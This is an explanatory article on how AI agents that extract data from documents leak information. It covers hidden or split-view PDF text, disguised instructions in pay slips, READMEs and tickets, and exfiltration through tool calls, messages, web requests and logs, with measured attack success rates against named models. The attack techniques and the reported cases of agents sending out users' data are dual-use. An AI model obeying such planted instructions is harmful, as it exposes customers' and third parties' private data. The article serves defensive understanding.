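# Data leakage and prompt injection in AI agents that extract data from documents

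## What an extraction agent does and where its data can escape

An extraction agent is an AI system that reads documents, returns chosen data from them and can call tools while doing so. Companies use these agents to turn customers' paperwork into database entries. Each agent uses a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, adds ordinary software that feeds documents to the model and passes on its results.

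Data can escape from such a system in two ways. An attacker can put text in a document that the model follows as an instruction, sending data to someone who has no right to it. Security researchers call this exfiltration. The agent can also release more data than the task or the recipient needs, which is called over-disclosure and can happen without an attacker. In both cases, the agent exposes an unrelated field, meaning a piece of data that it reads out, returns or sends although its task does not need it.

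In a hypothetical example, a lender uses an agent to check the income of loan applicants. Applicants upload pay slips and bank statements, and the agent returns five fields: name, employer, monthly pay, pay date and closing balance. It has four tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. They read documents, extract fields, look up customers in the lender's database and send messages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already sells a document service for lenders, and the document types in its sample response include pay slips, bank statements, identity documents, tax forms and credit card statements.

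### One application, from upload to delivery

Suppose an applicant called Dana Reyes uploads a pay slip and a bank statement. The lender's software stores the files and then extracts their text. It can copy any text a file already contains, but it needs optical character recognition to identify the letters in a scan or photograph. Microsoft's *Document Intelligence payStub model* combines character recognition with a trained model and returns the contents of a pay slip as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. Some model providers give the model both the text and an image of a page. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a system that turns each PDF page into an image and passes it to the model with the extracted text. The text and image can differ, because a file can hold text that a person looking at the page does not see.

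The software then assembles the prompt by joining the operator's instructions, a description of the available tools and the text of Dana's documents into a single input. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments. Here it calls the extraction tool, which pulls named fields from a document, to get the five fields. A field schema lists the fields the agent may return, with the type and format of each.

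The table shows the result of a normal call beside the result of a call that went wrong.

| Field | Normal call | Call with an unrelated field |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Dana Reyes | Dana Reyes |
| Employer | Harrow Mills Ltd | Harrow Mills Ltd |
| Monthly pay | 3,000.00 | 3,000.00 |
| Pay date | 2026-09-30 | 2026-09-30 |
| Closing balance | 1,412.60 | 1,412.60 |
| National identity number | (absent) | 000-00-0000 |

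The extra value doesn't prove an attack, because pay slips often carry an identity number and off-the-shelf extractors routinely return it. The sample output in *Get personal earnings statement fields*, ABBYY's documentation for one such product, has 18 fields, including a US social security number. The lender needs only four of them. Ocrolus' *Pay stub*, the schema of another extraction service, has fields for a taxpayer ID, marital status and bank account number. An operator who connects an off-the-shelf extractor to an agent therefore gives the model unrelated data even when the model makes no error.

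Format validation can catch the sixth field. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes one method, in which the developer supplies a schema that forbids additional properties. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar. After each token, it determines which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to effectively zero. If the schema has no key for an identity number, the model cannot add that key. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, training alone brought the model to 93% compliance, and adding the constraint brought it to 100%. At launch, a refusal, a length limit or parallel tool calls could still break the format.

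The larger gap is that such a check covers the format of the values but not their meaning. OpenAI warns that the model can still make mistakes inside the values, such as an error in a mathematical equation. The same gap can also let private data through. If the employer field accepts any string, then "Harrow Mills Ltd, ID 000-00-0000" passes the check. A pay date in a fixed format has little room for extra data, and a field that accepts only a listed set of options has less. A free-text field, such as "notes", has the most because it accepts any wording.

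After validation, the software writes the values to the lender's database and sends them to other recipients, perhaps a loan officer's screen or a credit-scoring partner. Each delivery lets someone else see the values, and a value that was harmless in the lender's own records may be one that should not be shared with the partner.

### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

Prompt injection was named in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the person using the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in material that the model will process for somebody else, and the model follows it as an instruction. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influenced an agent's actions,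 describes the same failure as treating untrusted data as guidance when it should be used only as evidence.

The agent should use Dana's pay slip as evidence of what she earns, without letting it control what the agent does next. The problem begins when the agent assembles the prompt, because this puts her document and the lender's instructions in the same stream of tokens.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that comparing the two attacks misleads people about how to fix prompt injection. Developers can fix SQL injection at its root with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat an input as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so he expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.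 He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own.

Model developers try to separate instructions from data by wrapping each part of the input in tags that give it a role, such as system instructions, user request or tool output. They train the model to give some roles more authority than others, so that it treats tool output as information and not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish roles by these tags. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, on a model's internal activations, using identical text under every tag so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then placed text written in the style of a user's request inside tool tags. In three of the models, the probes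 still gave it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text, so its style outweighed its tag.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test, they reworded attack texts to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is decent evidence that the style helps cause attacks to succeed, rather than merely correlating with success.

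Models do not obey every command they come across. Willison, a software developer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a model asked to summarise a web page would very probably obey a line on the page telling it to email the user's private data to a stranger. His estimate looks too high for the models that Ye and colleagues tested. Plainly worded commands succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where the figure was 26%. However, better-disguised versions of the same command succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts. An operator therefore cannot rely on a model to ignore commands in the text it processes, even though it often does.

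David C holds that the model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, but Ye and colleagues found that models do represent who is speaking, though they infer it from the style of the text rather than from the tags. If Ye and colleagues are right, a training method that made models give the tags more weight than style would be very valuable. They don't claim to have one, and they describe current defences as memorising known attacks.

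### The exits

Following an injected instruction or extracting too much data does damage only when data moves. In the lender's system, data can move through returned fields, tool arguments, messages, web requests and logs.

Data can leave through the returned fields or through tool arguments. Operators watch the returned fields more closely because somebody looks at the results. If an outside company hosts the customer look-up and the model adds Dana's identity number to a query that needs only her name, that company now has the number. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which presents a method for trimming tool calls before they run, ranks this kind of over-sharing as the most pervasive privacy threat to agents, on the grounds that it can affect every call and users never see it. The ranking reflects exposure more than measured harm, but it is hard to dispute that users don't see the over-sharing.

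Messages go to whatever address they are given, and they also pass between agents when an operator splits the work among several. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but sent the patient's whole medical record to a verification agent. An auditor who read only the final output would have missed this.

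Web requests can leak data, which is easy to overlook because they seem only to read it. The receiving server sees the address the agent requested, and that address can contain data. Microsoft describes how this can happen without the agent using a tool. The model's answer includes an image address that points to an attacker's server and contains the data, and the user's browser sends the data to that server when it automatically loads the image. Ordinary links can leak data in the same way, but only if someone follows them. Microsoft also lists covert channels, in which an observer learns one bit from whether the agent called a tool.

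*Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, a September 2025 post on Schneier on Security, describes a demonstration against Notion, a company that makes software for shared notes and documents. Hidden text in a PDF led Notion's agent to gather confidential client data and send it out through a web search. The case is similar to the lender's because the hidden text arrived in an uploaded document and the stolen data came from elsewhere in the customer's workspace. An operator who checked only the tools with "send" in their name would have overlooked the search tool as a way for data to leave.

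Logs can expose data long after the agent has sent it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test cases in which a user asks for a reasonable outbound action, such as an email or a file upload, and the agent attaches material containing passwords or keys. The outside service receives them in the call's arguments, and the local tool-call log keeps a copy in clear text. Even if the lender recalls a bad message, everyone who can read the log, including any outside monitoring company, can still read the number.

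### Who receives the data, and whose data it is

El Yagoubi and colleagues separate three conditions that people often confuse. Internal exposure means the agent has the data in its working text. This is often unavoidable, because the model can't read Dana's pay slip without reading the identity number printed on it. Effective leakage means the data has crossed a trust boundary against the operator's policy, for instance into a log or an outside tool. Real harm means an unauthorized person has obtained or used the data.

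Sources disagree about what counts as a leak. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a stricter standard of data minimisation, under which even an unneeded field in a message between two of the operator's own agents counts as a leak. They describe their leakage measure as a proxy for potential harm. Both standards are defensible, but percentages measured under one can't be compared with percentages measured under the other. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) takes a position between them, comparing channels by how far each turns data inside the system into data that someone outside can recover. That is probably the most useful measure for an operator deciding what to fix first.

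The seriousness of a leak also depends on whose data it exposes. If Dana plants an instruction in her own pay slip and the agent returns her own identity number to her, she learns nothing new. She might gain by making the agent misstate her pay, but that is fraud, not a leak. The serious cases involve data that the uploader could not otherwise get, such as other customers' records, which the look-up tool can reach, or the passwords, keys and internal instructions in the operator's systems.

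Uploaders also submit documents they did not write. A broker may submit files for dozens of clients, and a bank statement prints reference lines that other people typed when they made payments. An honest uploader can therefore bring in an attacker's text. A bank statement also names landlords, relatives and clinics, so over-disclosure can expose people who have never dealt with the lender.

Willison identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. The lender's agent meets all three because its ordinary tools let it look up customers, read uploads and send messages. This test works well for theft but doesn't cover over-disclosure, which can occur even when no document contains an attack.

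Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between 2023 and 2025. He writes that the vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data could leave. Those fixes left the models still prone to following stray instructions. A company that combines tools from different suppliers, as the lender does, has no single vendor to block that route for it.

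Proposals for preventing the leak take one of three approaches. The first is to keep the model from following planted instructions, either by training it to ignore commands in documents or by detecting and marking suspect text before the model acts on it. The second is to limit the agent's access, so that a model that does follow a planted instruction can read little data and has nowhere to send it. The third is to check each value and release it only if the task needs it and the recipient should have it.

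## How a document carries instructions that people do not see

A loan officer who opens Dana's pay slip sees the displayed page, but the lender's model may receive text that software extracted separately from the same file. If the page and the text differ, the file has a render-extract gap, and an attacker can use it to give the model an instruction that no reviewer would find by looking at the page. Attackers can also put instructions in photographs, file metadata or ordinary visible sentences.

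### Two readings of the same PDF

The Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* describes PDF as a format for exchanging and viewing documents independently of the systems that created them. A PDF page consists of drawing instructions and character codes, and each code selects a shape, called a glyph, from a font. Because the format's goal concerns appearance, a renderer, the software that draws the page, can draw it correctly without a record of which letter each glyph represents.

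The character codes in a PDF have no necessary connection to Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, according to an answer from Adobe's PDF experts that Kirkpatrick passed on to a web standards mailing list. An extractor therefore has to look up the character for each code. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes the order of the lookup. The extractor starts with a table called ToUnicode, which maps codes to characters. If the font has no such table, the extractor infers the character from the glyph's name, and if it finds no name, it treats the raw code as the character. An attribute called ActualText can also supply replacement text for a whole stretch of the page.

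Mappings from font codes to text characters let people search, copy and listen to PDFs whose fonts use unusual codes. ISO 32000, the PDF standard, doesn't require the mapped text to match the drawn page. Liu and Ming blame the systems that assume it does. They don't consider the possible mismatch a defect in the format, which is older than the practice of feeding PDFs to language models.

Developers can't easily add a check afterwards that ActualText matches the visible text. PDFium's *Current font need not contain part of ActualText*, a note on a code change in a widely used PDF library, argues against an old check that ignored ActualText if the current font contained none of its characters. The note suggests that the check may have been meant to stop phishing, but says that a malicious file could easily get around it and that it kept legitimate files from supplying characters missing from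 their fonts.

### Four families of gap

Liu and Ming call a file with such a gap a "split-view PDF". They confirmed 25 gaps and grouped them by cause into four families.

Three of the gaps are overrides, in which the file specifies text that differs from what the page shows. In one example, the page shows the word SAFE but its ActualText value is FRAUD, so an extractor that uses ActualText returns FRAUD. The ToUnicode table allows the same substitution for individual characters, so a code that draws an R can be extracted as an A wherever it occurs.

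Eleven gaps use hidden text, which the extractor recovers but a reader can't see because it is white on white, transparent, microscopic, beyond the edge of the page, underneath another object or in a layer that is switched off. In one test document, the page shows the review code LARK-27, but a hidden suffix turns the extracted code into LARK-27XQ9.

People already hide text in real documents. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found hidden instructions in CVs, research preprints and theses. Almost all of those in CVs told the model to recommend the candidate. A hidden instruction on one personal website told the model to send its current input to an outside address, apparently so that the owner could track which models had visited. Murray also found that pdftotext, a common extraction program, skips text in a switched-off PDF layer, while ChatGPT still receives it. An operator who inspects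 files with one extractor and feeds the model through another can therefore miss hidden text that the model receives.

Three other differences between what a person sees and what an extractor returns involve reading order. For example, suppose six words are arranged in two columns and three rows, and a person reads across them as A, B, C, D, E, F. If the file stores the left column before the right one, an extractor that follows the file's order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. On a pay slip with labels in one column and amounts in the next, an amount could end up matched to the wrong label.

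The remaining eight gaps come from font decoding. When a font lacks information the extractor needs, each program uses its own rules. For example, if a font has no ToUnicode table and its glyph names are in a different order, a page can show ABC while an extractor that relies on the names returns CAB. If certain descriptive fields are missing from the font, some extractors read the codes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of English ones. Liu and Ming found font structures of this kind in 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 cases they inspected by hand were harmless, so an operator can't simply reject every file that has them.

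Only the hidden-text family needs invisible text. The other 14 gaps leave everything on the page visible, so a filter that strips out invisible text has nothing to remove. Some are more useful for stealing data than others. An override can hold a complete instruction, as hidden text can, but the reading-order and font gaps mostly corrupt single values. For the lender, this is closer to fraud or error than to a leak, although a misplaced value could still put one person's data in another person's record.

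### What the split-view study measured

Liu and Ming looked for gaps in the standard instead of collecting known attacks. They used a language model to find places in a machine-readable version of the standard where two programs could reasonably behave differently, and treated its suggestions only as hypotheses. They turned the suggestions into 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF software. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. They merged duplicates, dropped cases that did not produce a stable visible page, and were left with the 25 gaps.

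They then tried the gaps on 16 processing stacks, meaning the software that turns a PDF into text. Every gap worked on at least one stack. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest gaps, with 9, and PDFium had the most, with 22. Acrobat's count makes it look slightly better than it is, because it failed to export any text on several of the font tests. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) had also found that every tool it tested that took text from the PDF source passed hidden prompts on as ordinary text.

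To test the seven commercial AI services, Liu and Ming wrote realistic one-page documents and made ordinary requests, such as a summary of a news article or a short answer from the document. An attack counted as successful if the response contained a claim or answer that existed only in the extracted text. The number of gaps on which a service failed ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

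The scoring rule favoured the attacker, since one success in ten calls was enough to count a gap as exposed. This made little difference, because the attack succeeded in at least eight of ten calls for 161 of the 169 exposed combinations of gap, task and service. As a control, the researchers removed the gap from each document, kept the visible story and the request unchanged, and repeated the test. No service produced the false claim in 1,260 control runs, which is strong evidence that the successes came from the extracted text and not from chance.

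The test strings were false claims and altered answers, not commands. The study therefore shows that an attacker's text reaches the model and that models treat it as part of the document. Liu and Ming did not test whether a model would obey an instruction that arrived the same way. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this depends heavily on how well the attacker disguises the command.

Extraction can also remove the evidence that text was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that reducing a PDF to plain text can discard coordinates, font details and drawing modes. The model then cannot tell that a sentence was white or off the page, and a check that runs on the extracted text can examine only the wording. Scanners for hidden text therefore inspect the file itself.

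### Why the model's name says little about the risk

Liu and Ming sent the same test documents to the same models by different routes. The table shows how many gaps, out of 25, each route exposed.

| Model | Vendor's API | Cloud host | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | not tested | 0 |

The same model scores differently on different routes because its score depends on the ingestion software, which turns the file into the model's input, rather than on the model itself. Three Anthropic models of very different ability, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exposed the same 15 gaps, presumably because they share one ingestion service.

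OpenAI's count of gaps fell from 21 to 18 with GPT-5.5. The three closed gaps all involved text that nobody could read because it was off the page, extremely small or squashed to zero height. The older GPT-5.4, when accessed through Azure, already lacked the same three gaps and one reading-order gap. Neither change closed any of the override gaps, and most of the font gaps remained open.

Running a model on the operator's own machines doesn't solve the problem either. Ollama and LM Studio, two applications for running models locally, have their own PDF extractors and give the model whatever these produce. Text from 16 of the gaps reached the model's input in Ollama, and text from 17 reached it in LM Studio.

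The counts date from March 2026, and vendors can change their ingestion software at any time. The lender therefore has to test the route its own files take and repeat the test after updates. Liu and Ming found that a four-page test file gave a different result on each of the 16 stacks. In a live service, the result is better evidence of how the software reads a file than of exactly which program is running. Both operators and attackers can use such a file to learn which version of a document reaches the model.

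### Reading the page as an image

An operator can close the render-extract gap by converting each page to an image and giving the model only the image, which keeps text that only the extractor can see out of the prompt. Gemini's web chat appeared to do this, exposing no gaps in files of 1, 40 or 80 pages. When Liu and Ming padded the file to 120 pages and put the attack on the last page, it exposed 21 gaps. They infer that the service switches to text extraction for long files, perhaps to save money, and the user saw no warning of the change. Several years of bank statements sent to a lender in one file could easily reach that length.

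When an operator sends page images alongside the extracted text, as Anthropic does, hidden instructions can still reach the model through the text. An operator who wants the model to read only images may have to convert the pages itself and split long files. Anthropic's *PDF support* gives a limit of 600 pages per request, or 100 for models that accept less input, and warns that dense files can use up the available space before they reach the page limit.

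Models also follow instructions less often when the instructions appear in an image instead of text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, attribute this to training, which teaches models to follow instructions in text but mostly to describe images. They gave six models two conflicting instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE", with one in text and the other in an image. Depending on the model, the models followed the text instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the image instruction.

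The researchers then turned untrusted text into images as a defence and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. On a test with user-supplied documents, the rate fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers who adapted to the defence did better, with a best result against GPT-5.4 mini of 17.8% with images, compared with 100% with text. The advantage may not last, because Zhang and colleagues also found that training a model on harmless instructions in images erodes it.

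Some cases are worse than the averages suggest. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same commands in text and image versions of 191 question-answering documents on six models. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, followed a command to add a marker to its answer in 74% of text cases and 5% of image cases. When the command was to replace the whole answer with a set phrase, the rates were 99% and 78%. Larger type and sharper images each raised the success rate of the replacement attack by more than 25 percentage points. A lender that improves its scans to extract fields more accurately may therefore also make planted commands more effective.

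Trying several wordings also helps the attacker. In a version of the test that put commands on a separate page, images initially reduced Qwen's compliance with the marker command by 37 points, but the reduction was 3 points after the attacker had tried eight wordings. Repeated attempts also removed most of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's protection against that command, but GPT-5-nano kept its protection.

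Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could transcribe more than 90% of the marker commands in images but carried out only 38% of them, so most of the failures were not caused by an inability to read the commands. They also examined how Qwen represents a command internally. When they blocked the rest of the model from using the positions that held a text command, the model no longer obeyed it. Blocking the part of an image that contained the command had little effect, because the software that encodes the image had already spread the command across the page. They had to block the whole page to stop the model from obeying the command.

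The researchers' most important result for extraction agents comes from a test on 89 documents. Qwen obeyed 1% of the commands in page images. When the researchers ran character recognition on those images and supplied the transcript as text, it obeyed 42%, despite the recognition errors. It obeyed 71% when given the original text. Software that converts every scan to text before the model sees it therefore loses most of the protection that images offer.

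### Scans, photographs and metadata

A plain scan has no separate text layer, so it can't have a render-extract gap, but the picture itself can contain a visible instruction, which printing and scanning don't remove. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack that matched the planted words to the font and style of their surroundings and still worked after the result was printed and photographed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested four models on images with text of varying size and visual quality, and linked both to whether the attack succeeded.

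Zhang and colleagues state that their defence does not protect against images that the attacker supplies. It assumes that the operator draws the image from text, in a plain style the operator chooses. If Dana uploads a photograph of her pay slip, she controls the image, so the defence does not apply. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that a detector that inspects only embedded text can miss an instruction in the pixels, while one that relies on character recognition can miss hidden text in the PDF. An operator who accepts both images and PDFs therefore needs both checks.

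Metadata, such as a document's title or the name of its source, reaches the model only if the operator's software puts it in the prompt. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) analyses an attack in which the attacker controls a single text field that names the source of some data, and the agent's own software copies that field into a model's prompt. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 221 injections in the metadata tags of web pages, across 61 hosts. This evidence comes from websites rather than customers' PDFs, but it shows that people do use metadata for prompt injection. Liu and Ming's 25 gaps don't include metadata, so a system could pass all their tests and still follow an instruction in a document's title.

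### Visible text that passes as routine

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, define visibility relative to a particular view of the document, so metadata is hidden only from reviewers whose software doesn't display it. They treat whether a reviewer understands the text as a separate question. A reviewer may see a sentence in a foreign language, or a string of encoded characters, without realising that the model can read it as a command.

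A plain sentence can also go unnoticed because neither a person nor a filter can tell from the sentence alone whether it is content or a legitimate command. Chang and colleagues give the example "Send the completed report to the address below." The agent should treat this as content to report if the user asked for a summary, but as a command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

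*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) includes a successful attack on a task much like the lender's, in which a Qwen model had to summarise a support ticket and extract the relevant information. The ticket was about 17 employees who couldn't submit their travel claims. A paragraph labelled as an internal note told the model to skip the summary and output technical details for administrators, and to guess a likely web address if the ticket didn't contain one. An office worker could easily mistake such a note for routine paperwork. How an agent acts on it depends on the tools the agent can call.

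Researchers now write test attacks with human readers in mind. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) sets rules for pairs of business messages, one harmless and one an attack, about matters such as invoices, audits and approvals. The attack must match the harmless message in tone and structure, come within 15 words of its length, and not mention models or prompts. It should also fool a careful human reader. Comparing the page with the extracted text would not catch such an attack, because the two match.

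An attacker can also split an instruction between documents. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a coding agent reads instructions on one web page to make its files available on a local server and to visit a second page, where it finds an instruction to open that server to the internet. If an instruction were split between Dana's pay slip and bank statement, a filter that checked each document separately could let both parts through, and the model would then read them together.

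## How an injected instruction becomes a leak

An instruction planted in Dana's pay slip can only change what the lender's model writes. Data leaks when the surrounding software acts on that output by running a tool call or passing a returned value to someone else. The agent can request extra fields from the extraction tool, copy data into a permitted field, open other documents or records, or send data out of the system. An attacker usually has to combine these actions, first to reach the data and then to get it out.

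### Four routes through the lender's agent

Suppose a fraudster posing as the payroll office of Dana's employer emails her a doctored pay slip, which she uploads in good faith. The fraudster has added a line telling the software that the national identity number is a required field. If the lender's extraction tool takes its list of field names from the model as an argument, the model can add the identity number to the list and the tool will return it. The model can't do this if a developer fixed the five names in the tool's code, but it already has the text of the pay slip in its prompt and can still use the number elsewhere.

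For example, the planted line could tell the model to write the identity number after the employer's name, and format validation would not catch this. The number then goes to everyone who receives the employer field, including the credit-scoring partner. The fraudster gains only if one of those recipients is an accomplice or passes the value on, so this route suits an attacker who can already see some of the lender's output.

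Adding structured fields to a tool call can lead a model to put secrets in them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* compared OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously on the user's machine, with SeClaw, a hardened variant. OpenClaw sent notifications as free prose, and the model decided whether to leave out a password. SeClaw used a tool call with a field for the message body, and some models put the real password there. In tests of whether passwords and keys crossed a trust boundary, GPT-5.4's failure rate fell from 68% on OpenClaw to 14% on SeClaw, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32% to 41%. The researchers attribute Gemini's increase to required fields, which it filled with values it had previously redacted. Many of these tests began with an ordinary user request, so they show that a permitted field can carry secrets but don't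 measure how often an attacker can put them there.

Opening other records does more damage, because it gives the attacker data that nobody uploaded with this application. The lender's look-up tool accepts a customer's name and returns that customer's record. If the agent follows an instruction in the doctored pay slip to look up everyone who works at Harrow Mills, the tool receives a series of valid requests that the agent has permission to make. The tool cannot check whether the loan officer's task or the pay slip prompted them.

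The agent then needs a way to send the records out, and a message is the simplest. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor, describes an office agent that could send emails and Teams messages without asking the user. PromptArmor used a planted instruction to make the agent send out financial and personal data, and reports that this often worked even when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7. An agent can also send records out through uploads and web requests. In the lender's system, every call in such a chain uses a tool that the agent also uses in its normal work.

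### A banking agent that emails its user's data

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, measured how often models carry out such a chain. They used the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test environment for attacks on agents, in which a fictitious agent with 11 tools pays bills, updates addresses and answers questions about an account. They planted a message, posing as a note from the user, that told the agent to email some of the user's data to an outside address before finishing its task. Their attacks targeted any data the agent saw while it worked, whereas AgentDojo's own leak tests covered only data inside material the attacker controlled.

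The researchers ran 16 user tasks on six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 4. The attack success rate was around 20% for most of them and 40% for Llama 4.

Compliance varied widely with the kind of data requested. When the planted message asked for the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases and Llama 4 in 55%. When it asked for the password alone, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When it asked for the password and one other item, most of the models that complied sent only the other item. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 leaked the password, in three and two of the 16 tasks respectively. When the message asked for the password and two other items, four of the six models leaked the password at least sometimes.

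Alizadeh and colleagues think the refusals come from safety training. They found the same pattern when they replaced the password with other highly sensitive data, including national identity and card numbers. If the pattern carries over to the lender, the model might refuse to reveal Dana's identity number but still reveal her pay, balance and address, the data it handles all day.

The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks, bringing the total to 48, with over 30 types of personal data. They report an average success rate of around 15% on this larger set. The larger test used only GPT-4o, so the lower rate doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 20%. In the paper's detailed results, GPT-4o's average was 7.8% on the original tasks and 11.4% on the full set, so it did worse on the wider range of tasks.

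Tasks about account information, profile and login management, and security alerts had the highest rates, while transfers and spending summaries had lower ones. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an injected request for personal data resembles a task that already involves retrieving such data, so the model treats it as more of the same work. Retrieving personal data is almost all that a lender's extraction agent does.

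The effect may be smaller than reported. The scoring code printed for one version of the test counts a value as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's output, so an agent that correctly answers a user's question about her balance could be scored as leaking it. If the researchers scored the 48 tasks the same way, some of the difference between task types would come from the scoring. The explanation is still plausible, but someone should repeat the test and count only data that reaches the attacker.

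Alizadeh and colleagues also tried four defences on GPT-4o. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed its tasks when there was no attack.

| Defence | Attack success, 16 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks | Tasks completed, 16 tasks | Tasks completed, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Restrict the agent to tools the task needs | 3.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
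| Stop when a classifier suspects an injection | 0% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool call | 0% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 79.1% |
| Mark tool output as data | 7.0% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 73.1% |

Repeating the user's request as a defence blocked every attack in a test of 16 tasks, though the agent completed less work. In a test of 48 tasks, the same defence let through 7.3% of attacks. An operator who tests a defence on only a few typical requests could easily overestimate how well it works.

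The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defences. Including the correct names of the user and the model raised their success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%. Anyone who forges a pay slip for Dana knows her name, but the user of the lender's agent is a loan officer, whose name may be harder to find.

### Newer models

All six of those models are now old. The OpenClaw study, from June 2026, includes 100 tasks in which an honest user asks the agent to read a file, email or document that contains a planted instruction. On OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 58% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61% against GPT-5.4, 65% against GPT-5.1 Codex and 67% against Gemini 3 Flash.

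These rates are mostly higher than those from the banking agent, but they cover more than leaks. An attack counted as successful if the agent departed from the user's instruction in the way the attacker wanted, for example by reporting that a document said "accept" when it said "reject". Only one of the five groups of tasks also included attempts to extract passwords and keys. The results therefore don't give a leak rate for these newer models, but they show that most of them still often followed planted text inside a real product. All three vendors have since released even newer models.

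### Instructions in documentation and in search results

An injected instruction need not look like an attack if the document's purpose is to tell the reader what to do. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 README files, which explain how to install software, and inserted instructions to send out a private file. They gave the files to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could control a computer. The attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time, counting only those in which the private data reached an outside server.

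Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. The position of the command in the file made little difference, but the method of sending the data did matter. In a small test, the agent uploaded the file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. Kao and colleagues think the model had learned to treat email as risky but not uploads. An agent that refuses to email a customer's data may therefore still upload it. It would also be unsafe to assume that an agent that refuses to upload data would refuse to email it, since PromptArmor's attack on Microsoft's agent used emails.

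The agent also followed links. Commands one link away from the README succeeded more often than commands in the README itself, and success declined beyond two links. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow only one level of links. This looks like a weak defence, because agents would still reach commands one link away, one of the positions where attacks succeeded most often in their own results.

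Human reviewers did not catch the instructions. The researchers asked 15 people who had used README files before to review three each and point out anything that needed clarifying or removing. Some complained about the planted sentence's grammar, but none identified it as suspicious. The reviewers did not know to look for attacks, so the result applies to ordinary reading, such as a loan officer glancing through an application, and not to a security check.

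Kao and colleagues also ran four models in a simulation and counted how often each called a function that would have leaked data. The rates, which measure attempted rather than successful leaks, ranged from 46% to 79%. OpenDevin, another agent they tried, wrote a correct command to transfer the file and failed only because its sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, blocked outgoing traffic.

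In those tests, the agent was already reading the document that contained the instruction. Many business agents instead search a large archive and read only the closest matches. The search software uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An attacker who adds a document to the archive must therefore get the search to select it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary malicious text never came up in response to natural questions on 11 standard collections. This is a fair criticism of earlier experiments that placed the attack directly in front of the model.

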